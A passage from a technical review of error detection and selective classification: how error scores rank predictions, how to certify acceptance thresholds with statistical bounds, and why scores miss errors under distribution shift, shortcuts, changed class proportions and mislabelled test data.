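The AUROC is 0.90, but the score does not help choose among the ten programs for either problem. Campos and colleagues found this pattern when they predicted whether the programs themselves were correct. Their predictors transferred between benchmarks largely because they detected problems on which the model tends to fail, and they had limited ability to rank solutions to the same problem.

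Recognising hard questions is still useful to an operator who gets one answer per question. A question's topic is a less reliable guide to errors than its difficulty. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that if a model makes more mistakes on history than on physics, a probe can do well by recognising history questions. Such a probe would flag a question about Abraham Lincoln that the model answers correctly, and would fail on a dataset containing only history questions.

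Researchers can remove such shortcuts one at a time. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses regression to subtract the effect of prompt length from each of a hidden state's 2,560 numbers before training the probe. This removes only the linear effects of length and leaves other shortcuts, such as topic, in place. Comparing two answers to the same question controls for much more. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trains a linear score on the difference between the hidden states of the two answers, so anything that contributes equally to both cancels out.

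Some evidence suggests that probes detect more than how hard people find a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probe with difficulty ratings calculated from students' results on the same competition problems. The probe predicted the model's failures better than the ratings did at every reasoning setting. A problem that is hard for one model can be easy for students or for another model, and the probe reflected some of that difference.

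Besides difficulty, a probe may detect whether the model judges its own answer to be right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) compared wrong answers that a model endorses with right answers that it rejects. When the model was highly confident in these judgements, directions learned from correctness labels often rated the wrong answers as more likely to be right. Lu then separated a direction for self-judgement from one for actual correctness in four models. In every model, the self-judgement direction carried over between mathematics and factual questions, but the correctness direction scored below chance.

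A probe that works on new datasets, like the one trained on TriviaQA, may therefore be measuring a general form of confidence. Such a probe can still predict errors better than the confidence a model states in words, which was often close to useless in the tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. But it would miss wrong answers that the model is confident in.

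## Choosing a threshold for accepting predictions

An error score ranks predictions, but an operator still has to choose the threshold at which a person should check them. Operators usually set a limit on selective risk, the fraction of accepted predictions that are wrong, such as 5%. Finding a threshold that meets this limit requires labelled examples from the population on which the classifier will be used.

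### Why the ranking doesn't set the threshold

Suppose a clinic uses a threshold that accepts 800 predictions, of which 40 (5%) are wrong. At a second clinic, errors are twice as common, but the score separates them from correct predictions just as well, so error AUROC is the same. The same threshold now accepts about 80 errors for every 760 correct predictions, so about 9.5% of accepted predictions are wrong.

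If softmax probabilities were accurate, an operator could calculate the expected number of errors without labels by summing 1 − p₁ over the accepted predictions. For Gogulapati's overconfident network, this sum is only 19 on the 1,000 images used to fit the fusion, while the actual number of errors is 76.

Even with labels, if we pick the threshold that accepts the most examples with 5% of them wrong, the error rate on new inputs may be higher. In a small sample, some thresholds have a lower error rate by chance, and this rule tends to select them. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which studied when to accept the consensus of medical language models, found that the risk could exceed the target when thresholds were set directly from quantiles of the labelled data. With a statistical correction, the risk stayed below the target at every certified level.

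### A procedure with a guarantee

Gogulapati applied a standard correction of this kind, with up to 1,000 labelled calibration images that were not used to train the classifier or fit the scores.

1. Fix the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration label. For each of five error scores, these were 21 evenly spaced quantiles of its values on the fusion-fitting images.
2. Apply each threshold to the calibration images. Count the accepted images, m, and the errors among them, k.
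3. Compute an upper bound on the selective risk in the whole population, allowing for the number of rules tried.
4. Discard every rule that accepts fewer than 20 calibration images or has a bound above the target. Of the rest, keep the one that accepts most. If none is left, accept nothing.

The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the error rate U at which a sample of m accepted images would contain k errors or fewer with only a small probability δ. With no errors, that probability is (1 − U)ᵐ, so

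U = 1 − δ^(1/m)

Suppose a single threshold, chosen in advance, accepts 200 calibration images, and the classifier gets all of them right. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the upper bound on the error rate is U = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%. If the true error rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 samples of 200 accepted images would be free of errors. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives a shortcut for the error-free case, 3 divided by the number of trials, which is also 1.5% here.

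Each additional rule adds another chance that some bound is too low. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of rules. Gogulapati used five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set, giving 315 rules, each with a δ of about 0.00016. The table applies the formula to different numbers of rules.

| Rules tried | Bound with 0 errors among 200 | Bound with 1 error among 200 | Error-free images needed for a 5% target |
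|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 59 |
| 21 | 3.0% | 4.1% | 118 |
| 315 | 4.3% | 5.5% | 171 |

With 315 rules, a single error among 200 accepted images is enough to miss a 5% target.

With a probability of at least 95% over the draw of calibration images, all 315 bounds hold at once, so the operator can pick any rule after seeing the results. This guarantee assumes that the calibration images and future images are independent draws from one population. A thousand scans from 50 patients would violate this assumption, because scans of the same patient resemble each other. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) applies the same kind of bound to language models' answers and uses only one answer per problem for this reason. The guarantee covers the long-run error rate, so a particular batch of accepted predictions can still contain more errors than the target allows.

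### How much ShiftGuard could accept

These are the shares of the 10,000 test images that Gogulapati's certified rules accepted at a 5% target.

| Score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 | Observed error rate among accepted, with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% | 2.06% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| Centroid distance | none | none | 62.0% | 1.65% |
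| Confidence, entropy and distance | none | 67.7% | 80.6% | 2.21% |

The observed error rates are far below 5% because the correction for testing 315 rules is severe. The entropy rule accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images with 15 errors, a rate of 1.8%. The upper bound on its error rate was 4.03% after the correction, but would have been about 2.7% if only one rule had been tested.

The three-signal fusion accepted fewer images than entropy because it ranked errors less well, and a small calibration set made this worse. To pass, a rule had to accept at least 171 of the 250 images with no errors, or at least 220 with one error. The entropy rule accepted 178 with no errors. Every fused-score rule that accepted enough images also accepted too many errors.

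Chance probably contributed to this contrast. On the test images, 0.65% of the predictions accepted by that entropy rule were wrong. At that rate, only about 31% of samples of 178 accepted images would contain no errors, so with another 250 calibration images, entropy would probably also have failed to get a certificate at this threshold. The fused score had an error rate of 1.59% at 70% coverage, and at that rate about 6% of comparable samples would contain no errors. The fused score is worse, but 250 images are too few to certify either score reliably.

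At a 10% error target, 250 images were enough to obtain a certificate for every score. The fused score accepted 88.3% of test images, and entropy accepted 88.6%. This target barely tests the scores, because the classifier gets only 7.1% of all test images wrong, so accepting every prediction could meet it.

### Getting more from few labels

Fewer rules make the bound tighter. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm, which *When should we trust the annotation?* also uses, searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range. With 1,000 calibration examples, it examines at most ten thresholds, so it divides δ by ten.

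Another way is to choose one threshold on separate labelled data, then compute a single uncorrected bound on the calibration data. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tried both approaches on a system that selects answers with the help of formal proofs. Choosing one threshold first produced a certificate in 12 of 20 random data splits, while the Bonferroni correction produced none.

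Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction. It starts at the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. But the strictest thresholds accept very few examples, and even ten examples without an error only bound the error rate at 26%, so the search may stop immediately. *Unanimously Wrong* kept the Bonferroni correction because one early error can end the search even when a looser threshold would pass. Balaji instead starts the search at a threshold that accepts enough examples to pass. With a target of three quarters of each model's error rate, average coverage rose from 5% with the Bonferroni correction to 16%.

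Balaji's experiments also include a comparison that most studies of language models lack, between a linear probe on hidden states and a logistic regression on five statistics of the token probabilities, trained on the same labels. Both were used to accept or reject seven models' solutions to school mathematics problems. With the target set at each model's own error rate, the probe gave higher certified coverage for all seven models, by a factor of 1.8 on average. This is direct evidence that hidden states can help identify wrong answers, although the five statistics may leave out some of the information in the token probabilities.

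A certificate that the procedure rarely issues deserves less trust than its confidence level suggests. The 95% or 90% confidence level applies across all calibration samples, including those where the procedure accepts no predictions and so can't fail. If δ is the allowed failure rate and the procedure issues a certificate in a share P of samples, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ/P. In one of Balaji's simulations, with 78 calibration problems and a demanding target, the procedure issued a certificate in only 0.4% of samples. Of those certificates, 69% were wrong, though most of the wrong ones missed their target only slightly. The overall failure rate was still about 0.3%, well within the 10% allowed.

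### When the population changes

A threshold chosen on one source of data can fail badly on another. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) trained three networks to sort retinal photographs from two eye hospitals in Bangladesh into nine diagnoses. They averaged the networks' probabilities and chose a softmax-confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy on validation images. They then applied the same threshold to test images from the same source and to two outside collections, JSIEC and RFMiD.

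| Test images | Accuracy on all images | Share accepted | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 90.9% | 88% | 94.7% |
| JSIEC | 77.3% | 67% | 85.0% |
| RFMiD | 57.5% | 59% | 66.5% |

The error rate among accepted images was three times the intended 5% on JSIEC and nearly seven times on RFMiD. Confidence fell on these outside images, so the threshold rejected many more of them, but accuracy fell much more than confidence did. The threshold had no certified bound, and a bound certified on images from the original hospitals would not have covered the outside images.

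With labels from JSIEC, an operator could have chosen a stricter threshold and reached 90% accuracy while accepting 51.5% of the images. On RFMiD, reaching the same accuracy would have required accepting only 14.1%. The ranking had also deteriorated on RFMiD (error AUROC 0.68, compared with 0.87 on images from the original source), which changing the threshold cannot fix.

A threshold can also fail when the scores still rank inputs well. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested a chest X-ray network at a second hospital. The network's threshold for reporting oedema (fluid in the lungs) caught 42.4% of cases at the first hospital but 0.8% at the second, although the network still ranked patients with an AUROC above 0.82. The scores had shifted relative to the fixed threshold. This threshold was for making a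 diagnosis rather than accepting one, but the same kind of shift can make an acceptance threshold fail.

Whether a certified threshold holds on a new task seems to depend largely on how hard that task is for the model. When Balaji applied certified thresholds to other benchmarks, the error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder for the model, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. An operator may not know in advance whether a new task will be harder or easier.

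Unlabelled inputs from a new population are not enough, in general, to choose a threshold for it. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that two populations can have identical inputs but need different thresholds because their labels differ. The theorem concerns classifiers that output sets of possible labels, but the same reasoning applies to accepting single predictions. If the labels of all accepted images changed, the error rate among them could go from 0 to 100% without any change in the images or their scores.

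Further assumptions can make labels unnecessary. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label for a given input does not. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) shows how to estimate a model's error on a new population under this assumption. For example, suppose the model is wrong on 2% of accepted photographs from one camera and 10% from another. If nine tenths of a hospital's accepted photographs come from the second camera, the expected error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%. But only labels can confirm that each camera's error rate is the same at that hospital. Sourav and colleagues tried corrections that assume that only the frequencies of the diagnoses had changed. One of these corrections improved the averaged networks' ranking of errors on JSIEC but worsened it on RFMiD.

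Labeling some of the new data is the more dependable remedy. *TRUST* (2026), a study of breast cancer screening, left its model unchanged on a new dataset but chose the threshold again using 20% of the cases and tested it on the other 80%. The number of labels needed depends on how far the true error rate is below the target. To certify that a threshold chosen in advance meets a 5% target, an operator needs 59 accepted images with no errors, but if the true error rate is 2%, the threshold has only about a 30% chance of passing. With 311 accepted images, it can pass with up to nine errors, and the chance of passing rises to about 90%.

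### The labels needed to choose a score

An operator may also want to know which score to threshold. In Kuboyama's comparison, proving which of softmax confidence, entropy and probability margin had the best AUGRC required labels for most of the 10,000 images. Accuracy is the same for all three scores because they are applied to the same predictions, so comparing it would take no labels. AUGRC also depends on how a score ranks the images, so the label of any image that two scores rank differently can affect the comparison.

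Suppose ranking by confidence accepts image A before image B, and ranking by margin accepts B before A. The margin does better on this pair if the classifier gets only A wrong, and confidence does better if it gets only B wrong. Kuboyama's procedure first reads the labels that could change the comparison most. After each label, it checks whether the leading score would stay ahead even if all the unread labels were as unfavorable to it as possible, and if so, it stops.

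| Network and dataset | Labels read to prove the best score | Fewest that would have sufficed | Labels read if a loss of 0.0005 in AUGRC is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 45% | 60% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 88% | 50% | 54% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 68% | 34% | 57% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 79% | 67% | 50% |

Finding an exact answer took 70 to 87% of the labels in six further combinations of network and dataset. The third column can be calculated only once every label is known, so it is useful only as a benchmark. In the original four cases, reading the labels in random order took 98% of them on average.

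These proofs cover only the 10,000 images in each set, and a different score could be best on future images. A statistical comparison on a random sample would need fewer labels if the operator accepts some chance of error. An operator who only needs a safe threshold can skip finding the best score and instead include several scores among the rules to be certified. With 21 thresholds per score, going from one score to five raises the number of error-free images needed for a 5% target from 118 to 150.

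## Errors that these scores miss

Some errors can't be detected by any score computed from the input. Others are missed only by certain scores, for reasons that depend on what caused the classifier's mistake.

### The best possible ranking

A photograph may be too blurred to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog. If the classifier predicts "cat", that prediction has some probability of being wrong. Ranking inputs by this probability gives the highest error AUROC that any score computed from the same information can reach. Kalita and Singh derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best way to separate two groups.

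Even this ideal score ranks many pairs wrongly. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 predictions each have an error probability of 0.4 and the other 500 each have one of 0.02. On average, 200 predictions in the first group and 10 in the second are wrong, leaving 300 and 490 that are right.

| Error probability of the wrong prediction | Error probability of the right prediction | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
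| 0.4 | 0.02 | 200 × 490 = 98,000 | 98,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 200 × 300 = 60,000 | 30,000 (ties count half) |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 10 × 490 = 4,900 | 2,450 (ties count half) |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 10 × 300 = 3,000 | 0 |

The best possible AUROC is therefore 130,450/165,900, or about 0.79. No threshold can bring the expected error rate among accepted predictions below 2% either.

The ceiling on AUROC also depends on the score's input. If a network gives a clear photograph of a dog the same feature vector as many photographs of cats, a score computed from the image could still detect the error, but one computed from the feature vector could not. The true error probabilities in real datasets are unknown, so an AUROC of 0.79 might come from the best possible score on a hard task or a mediocre score on an easy one.

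### How far real classifiers fall short

Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier's accuracy on the predictions it accepts with the accuracy that a perfect order would give. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, a perfect order accepts only right predictions until coverage c reaches a, and has to accept errors after that:

best accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

In the example above, a is 0.79. At 80% coverage, a perfect order would have an accuracy of 98.8%, while ranking by the true error probability gives 83.8%. No score could make this gap of 15 percentage points smaller. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives excess AURC.

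Rabanser and Papernot then derive an upper limit on the gap as a sum of five terms.

| Source of the gap | What the term covers | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain labels | errors that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted inputs | several labels per input, to measure the uncertainty |
| Limited classifier | further errors on the accepted inputs, because the classifier falls short of the best possible one | a larger or pretrained network |
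| Ranking | accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong inputs | ensembles, or scores that use the features |
| Sampling | chance variation, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test inputs | more validation data |
| Training and shift | incomplete training, and differences between training and test data | better training, or adapting to the new data |

The ranking term is the classifier's average chance of being right on the best possible selection of inputs, minus its average chance of being right on the inputs the score accepts. It is zero in the example, where the gap comes entirely from uncertain labels.

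These terms add up to an upper limit on the gap, rather than dividing it into exact shares. The first two alone add up to the error rate among accepted predictions, which is never smaller than the gap, so adding the ranking term makes the limit looser than necessary. Rabanser and Papernot also acknowledge that the terms interact. For example, using a larger network can improve both the predictions and the ranking.

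In their experiments, larger networks came closer to a perfect order on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. Stronger corruption of CIFAR-10 images moved a classifier further from that order, and so did testing a cancer detector on tissue from another hospital. They also tested Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, which they sorted by how far people and language models agreed on the answers.

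| MMLU questions | Excess AURC of softmax confidence |
|---|---|
| All | 0.107 |
| Easiest quarter | 0.018 |
| Noisiest quarter | 0.316 |

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to uncertain labels, but the noisiest questions are probably also harder, and excess AURC depends on accuracy. Still, the ranking on those questions was clearly poor. A random order has an average excess AURC of −a ln a, where a is the accuracy, and this is never more than 0.37. Softmax confidence therefore removed at most about a seventh of the excess expected from a random order. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had an excess AURC of 0.082 over all the questions.

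### Same inputs, different labels

A classifier can also be applied to data whose labels follow a different rule from the training labels. Suppose a bank tightens its definition of a risky loan, so that some applications once labelled "safe" are now "risky". The applications themselves haven't changed. An error score depends only on the input and the trained networks, so each application keeps the same score even though some predictions that were correct are now wrong.

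In the worst case with two classes, the new population has the same inputs as the old one but every label is switched, so unlabelled data cannot reveal the change. Every correct prediction becomes wrong and vice versa, and a score's AUROC goes from A to 1 − A, for example from 0.90 to 0.10.

In one experiment, *When to Trust a PFN* changed the labels of tabular data but not the inputs. On nine of ten datasets, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, while the shift detector's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without the shift.

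Assumptions about the shift can make the problem solvable. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a condition for estimating, without labels, the accuracy on new data of a classifier that could be any function of the input. The assumptions, together with the labelled training data and the unlabelled new inputs, must leave only one possible probability for each label given each input. Two common assumptions meet this condition when the training data cover the new inputs well enough.

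Under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, each prediction keeps its error probability, so a score that equals this probability is still the best possible. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the inputs within each class look the same as before. The probability of each class then changes by a known rule:

new probability of class k ∝ old probability of class k × (new share of class k / old share of class k)

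Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a particular photograph has a 60% probability of showing a cat. The classifier is then used on a new set with a larger share of photographs that look like cats. Under covariate shift, the prediction "cat" for this photograph still has a 40% chance of being wrong. Under label shift that has made three quarters of the animals cats, the probabilities of cat and dog become proportional to 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of an error falls to 18%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data* shows that no single method works for both kinds of shift when the operator doesn't know which one has occurred.

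### Confident errors with typical features

In principle, some score could catch each of the remaining errors. The next table lists four kinds and why common scores miss them.

| Kind of error | Softmax confidence | Distance to training features | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features typical of the wrong class | high | small | low, if every network makes the same mistake |
| Shortcut learned from the training data | high, if the shortcut is strong | small, if the features mainly reflect the shortcut | low, because the networks share the training data |
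| Changed class proportions | too high for common classes | small, if rare classes lie among common ones | low, because every network learned the old proportions |
| Unfamiliar class | high, if it resembles a known class | small, if it resembles a known class | low, if the networks choose the same known class |

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY, which adds a feature distance to softmax confidence, can't detect confident errors of the first kind. If an image of a dog has a feature vector deep among those of cats, its residual is ordinary for a cat and its Trust Score is high. They argue that only some hard errors are like this. Many of the misclassified photographs in ImageNet-A still have unusual residuals, which is why CANARY improves on softmax confidence there. For the remaining errors, they suggest adding signals such as the distance to a decision boundary or a measurement of the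 raw image.

Even on ordinary images, misclassified images may not lie much further from the predicted class than correctly classified ones. In Gogulapati's test, the average standardized distance to the predicted class's centroid was 0.71 for wrong predictions and 0.56 for correct ones.

A score can have a high overall AUROC and still fail completely to detect confident errors. Suppose a score divides 1,000 predictions into two groups and gives every prediction in a group the same value. The suspect group has 100 predictions, of which 60 are wrong, and the safe group has 900, of which 9 are wrong. The overall AUROC is 0.91, but within the safe group it is 0.5. An operator who accepts those 900 predictions cannot use the score to find the nine errors among them. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) makes the related point that two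 scores with equal AUROC can leave different concentrations of errors among the most confident predictions.

Kalita and Singh tested error detection on predictions with at least 90% confidence. The logit margin's AUROC was 0.773, compared with averages of 0.87 to 0.92 over all predictions, and their consistency score reached only 0.692. Each run had about 600 such predictions and only 15 errors, so individual results are imprecise, but the margin clearly still helped detect errors.

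*RAT* (2025) reports the same pattern for a wider set of scores. The AUROC of every score fell as the minimum confidence rose. Some decline is expected, because the restriction removes the easy comparisons between high-confidence right predictions and low-confidence wrong ones. The AUROC fell least for the robust radius, which estimates how large a deliberately misleading change to the image must be before the prediction changes. However, the robust radius did not rank better overall in every test. On CIFAR-100, with a network trained by the paper's own method, its AUROC was 0.893, compared with 0.894 for a tuned version of softmax confidence.

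### Shortcuts learned from the training data

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but doesn't determine it. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes one in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with a chest tube. A network trained to detect the fluid can learn to detect tubes and other devices instead. It may then confidently predict no fluid in patients who have the condition but no tube, including those whom doctors have not yet diagnosed or treated.

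Softmax confidence is high for these errors because the missing tube counts as strong evidence. Training more networks on the same X-rays may not help, since they can all learn the same shortcut. Jones and colleagues got similar results whether they used softmax confidence or Monte Carlo dropout to decide which predictions to reject.

Shortcuts also affect large pretrained models. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. In one test, the models had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds against land or water backgrounds. Swapping the background behind the same bird changed the logit margin. A margin can therefore be large because the bird and the background point to the same class, even if the bird itself is hard to recognise. With two classes, softmax confidence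 ranks images exactly as the margin does, so it has the same weakness.

### Groups that gain least from rejection

Shortcut errors occur mostly in groups where the shortcut doesn't work, such as patients with fluid but no tube. Rejecting uncertain predictions usually raises average accuracy, but it can help these groups less. Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each with a known shortcut. They defined each group by its true label and whether the shortcut was present, then measured each group's accuracy as they rejected more predictions.

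On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair colour and the shortcut was gender, accepting only the more confident predictions made the least accurate group even less accurate. Within that group, the network was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident. Results for the least accurate group were mixed on the bird images, X-rays and online comments. On pairs of sentences, accepting only the most confident half of all predictions raised the least accurate group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the second-least accurate group's rose from 77% to 95%.

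The explanation is the ratio of a group's confident errors to its confident correct predictions. Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which equals its confidence if it is correct and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Rejection removes the predictions with margins closest to zero. In an invented example, each group's margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the system rejects every prediction with a confidence below 1.

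| Group's average margin | Accuracy before rejection | Accuracy after rejection | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 97.7% | 99.8% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 82.2% | 38% |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 17.8% | 38% |

The group with an average of 0.5 becomes more accurate but loses most of its predictions. The group with an average of −0.5 loses just as many and becomes less accurate. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions that includes this one, a group's accuracy before rejection determines whether rejection helps or harms it.

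Each classifier was also compared with a reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but draws them at random, without regard to group. The worst groups did substantially worse under softmax confidence than under this reference. Training the network to be about equally accurate on every group largely removed the problem, and rejecting low-confidence inputs then improved accuracy on every group. However, this training requires a group label for each training example.

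Later studies found similar effects. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested rejecting uncertain predictions of people's income. Rejection reduced the share of high earners mislabelled as low earners among white men but raised it in the other groups. The largest difference, between white men and black women, was 40 percentage points. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that predictions tend to be more uncertain for under-represented groups, so a system that withholds uncertain predictions withholds more of the predictions about those groups.

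In Sahoo and colleagues' test on bird images, one model's error rate among accepted predictions was 28.1% for the worst group, compared with 22.7% under the reference that ignores groups. They also measured the coverage gap, the share of all images accepted minus the share accepted in the group with the fewest acceptances. They set the threshold to accept about 80% of images.

| Test and model | Coverage gap with the margin | Coverage gap with maximum logit | Change in overall error rate with maximum logit |
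|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 points | 4.2 points | +2.3 points |
| Birds, LAION CLIP | 22.0 points | 4.0 points | +1.9 points |
| Birds, SigLIP | 15.6 points | 6.2 points | +1.5 points |

The maximum-logit score distributed rejections more evenly but missed more errors. On NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, it raised the overall error rate by about 4 points and the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. The coverage gap changed little for one model and fell by 2.6 and 4.3 points for the other two.

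Making a score less informative can also reduce a coverage gap, since accepting inputs at random accepts the same share of every group on average. Sahoo and colleagues therefore used the margin mixed with random noise as a baseline. On the birds, maximum logit had a lower error rate than a noisy margin with the same coverage gap. For OpenAI CLIP on NICO++, a noisy margin was at least as good as maximum logit on both error rate and coverage gap. An evaluation of fairness therefore has to report the error rate along with each group's coverage.

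### Changed class proportions

A network's probabilities reflect how common each class was in its training data. Suppose those data contain 50 dogs for every cat, and an image has features that are ten times as common among cats as among dogs. The odds are 50 to 10 in favour of "dog", so an accurate network gives "dog" 83%. If cats and dogs are equally common where the network is used, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of "cat". The prediction "dog" is wrong for 91% of such images there, but its softmax error score is only 0.17.

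Kalita and Singh produced this failure on purpose by training a new last layer for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 98% of the birds and cats removed. They then tested it on equal numbers of every class. The share of birds and cats it recognised fell from 77% to 9%, but its predictions for these animals still stayed the same under 82% of mild changes to the image, down from 87%. Checking the stability of its predictions would therefore have given little warning.

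Correcting the logits for the new proportions can help. When Kalita and Singh did this on retinal scans using the true proportions in the test data, the share of drusen cases that the networks recognised rose from 14% to 53%. An operator without labels has to estimate the proportions, and the correction then closed only about 15% of the gap between accuracy and consistency, compared with 40% using the true proportions. Changed proportions also alter the mix of inputs, so a monitor may detect that something has changed. *When to Trust a PFN* found that this worked where the alteration was large, but it doesn't identify which predictions are wrong.

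### Unfamiliar classes and altered inputs

If a network has no output for an input's class, every possible prediction is wrong. For example, a network trained on dogs but not wolves can classify a wolf as a dog with high confidence and give it a feature vector typical of dogs.

Kalita and Singh used 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to test how well several scores separate ordinary CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. When the unfamiliar images were pictures of house numbers, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.890 and Mahalanobis distance, which is computed from the feature vector, had an AUROC of 0.889. When they were CIFAR-100 images, which are more like the training images, the AUROCs fell to 0.853 for softmax confidence and 0.801 for Mahalanobis distance, so using the feature vector gave no advantage on this harder test.

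People can also deliberately alter an input so that a network misclassifies it with high confidence. If they know which error score is in use, they may be able to make the score miss the error as well.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Some apparent misses come from wrong labels in the test data. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog" and the network predicts "cat", the evaluation counts the correct prediction as an error. If a score rates that prediction as likely to be correct, the evaluation wrongly records a miss.

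Wrong test labels distort the evaluation of a score most when the classifier is accurate. Suppose a test set has 10,000 labels, of which a random 1% are wrong, and a score ranks every real error above every correct prediction. Assume also that no wrong prediction matches a wrong label. Correct predictions with wrong labels look like any other correct predictions to the score, so on average they rank in the middle of the correct predictions.

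| Real error rate | Predictions that are really wrong | Right predictions counted as wrong | Measured AUROC of the perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 80 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 500 | 95 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 0.75 |

When a classifier's real error rate is 1%, about half of its recorded errors are labelling mistakes. A score that found every real error would then have a measured AUROC of 0.75 and look worse than most scores in use.

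People mislabel ambiguous images more often than clear ones, so real labelling mistakes are not purely random. Rabanser and Papernot tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images that several people had relabelled. The more those people disagreed about a set of images, the further the classifier was from a perfect order. Disagreement can come from careless labelling or from images that nobody could label with certainty, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels.

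AURC gives most weight to the errors that look safest, so it is especially sensitive to wrong labels. Checking those errors by hand takes little effort and shows how many are real, but it won't reveal labelling mistakes that the network has learned and repeats.
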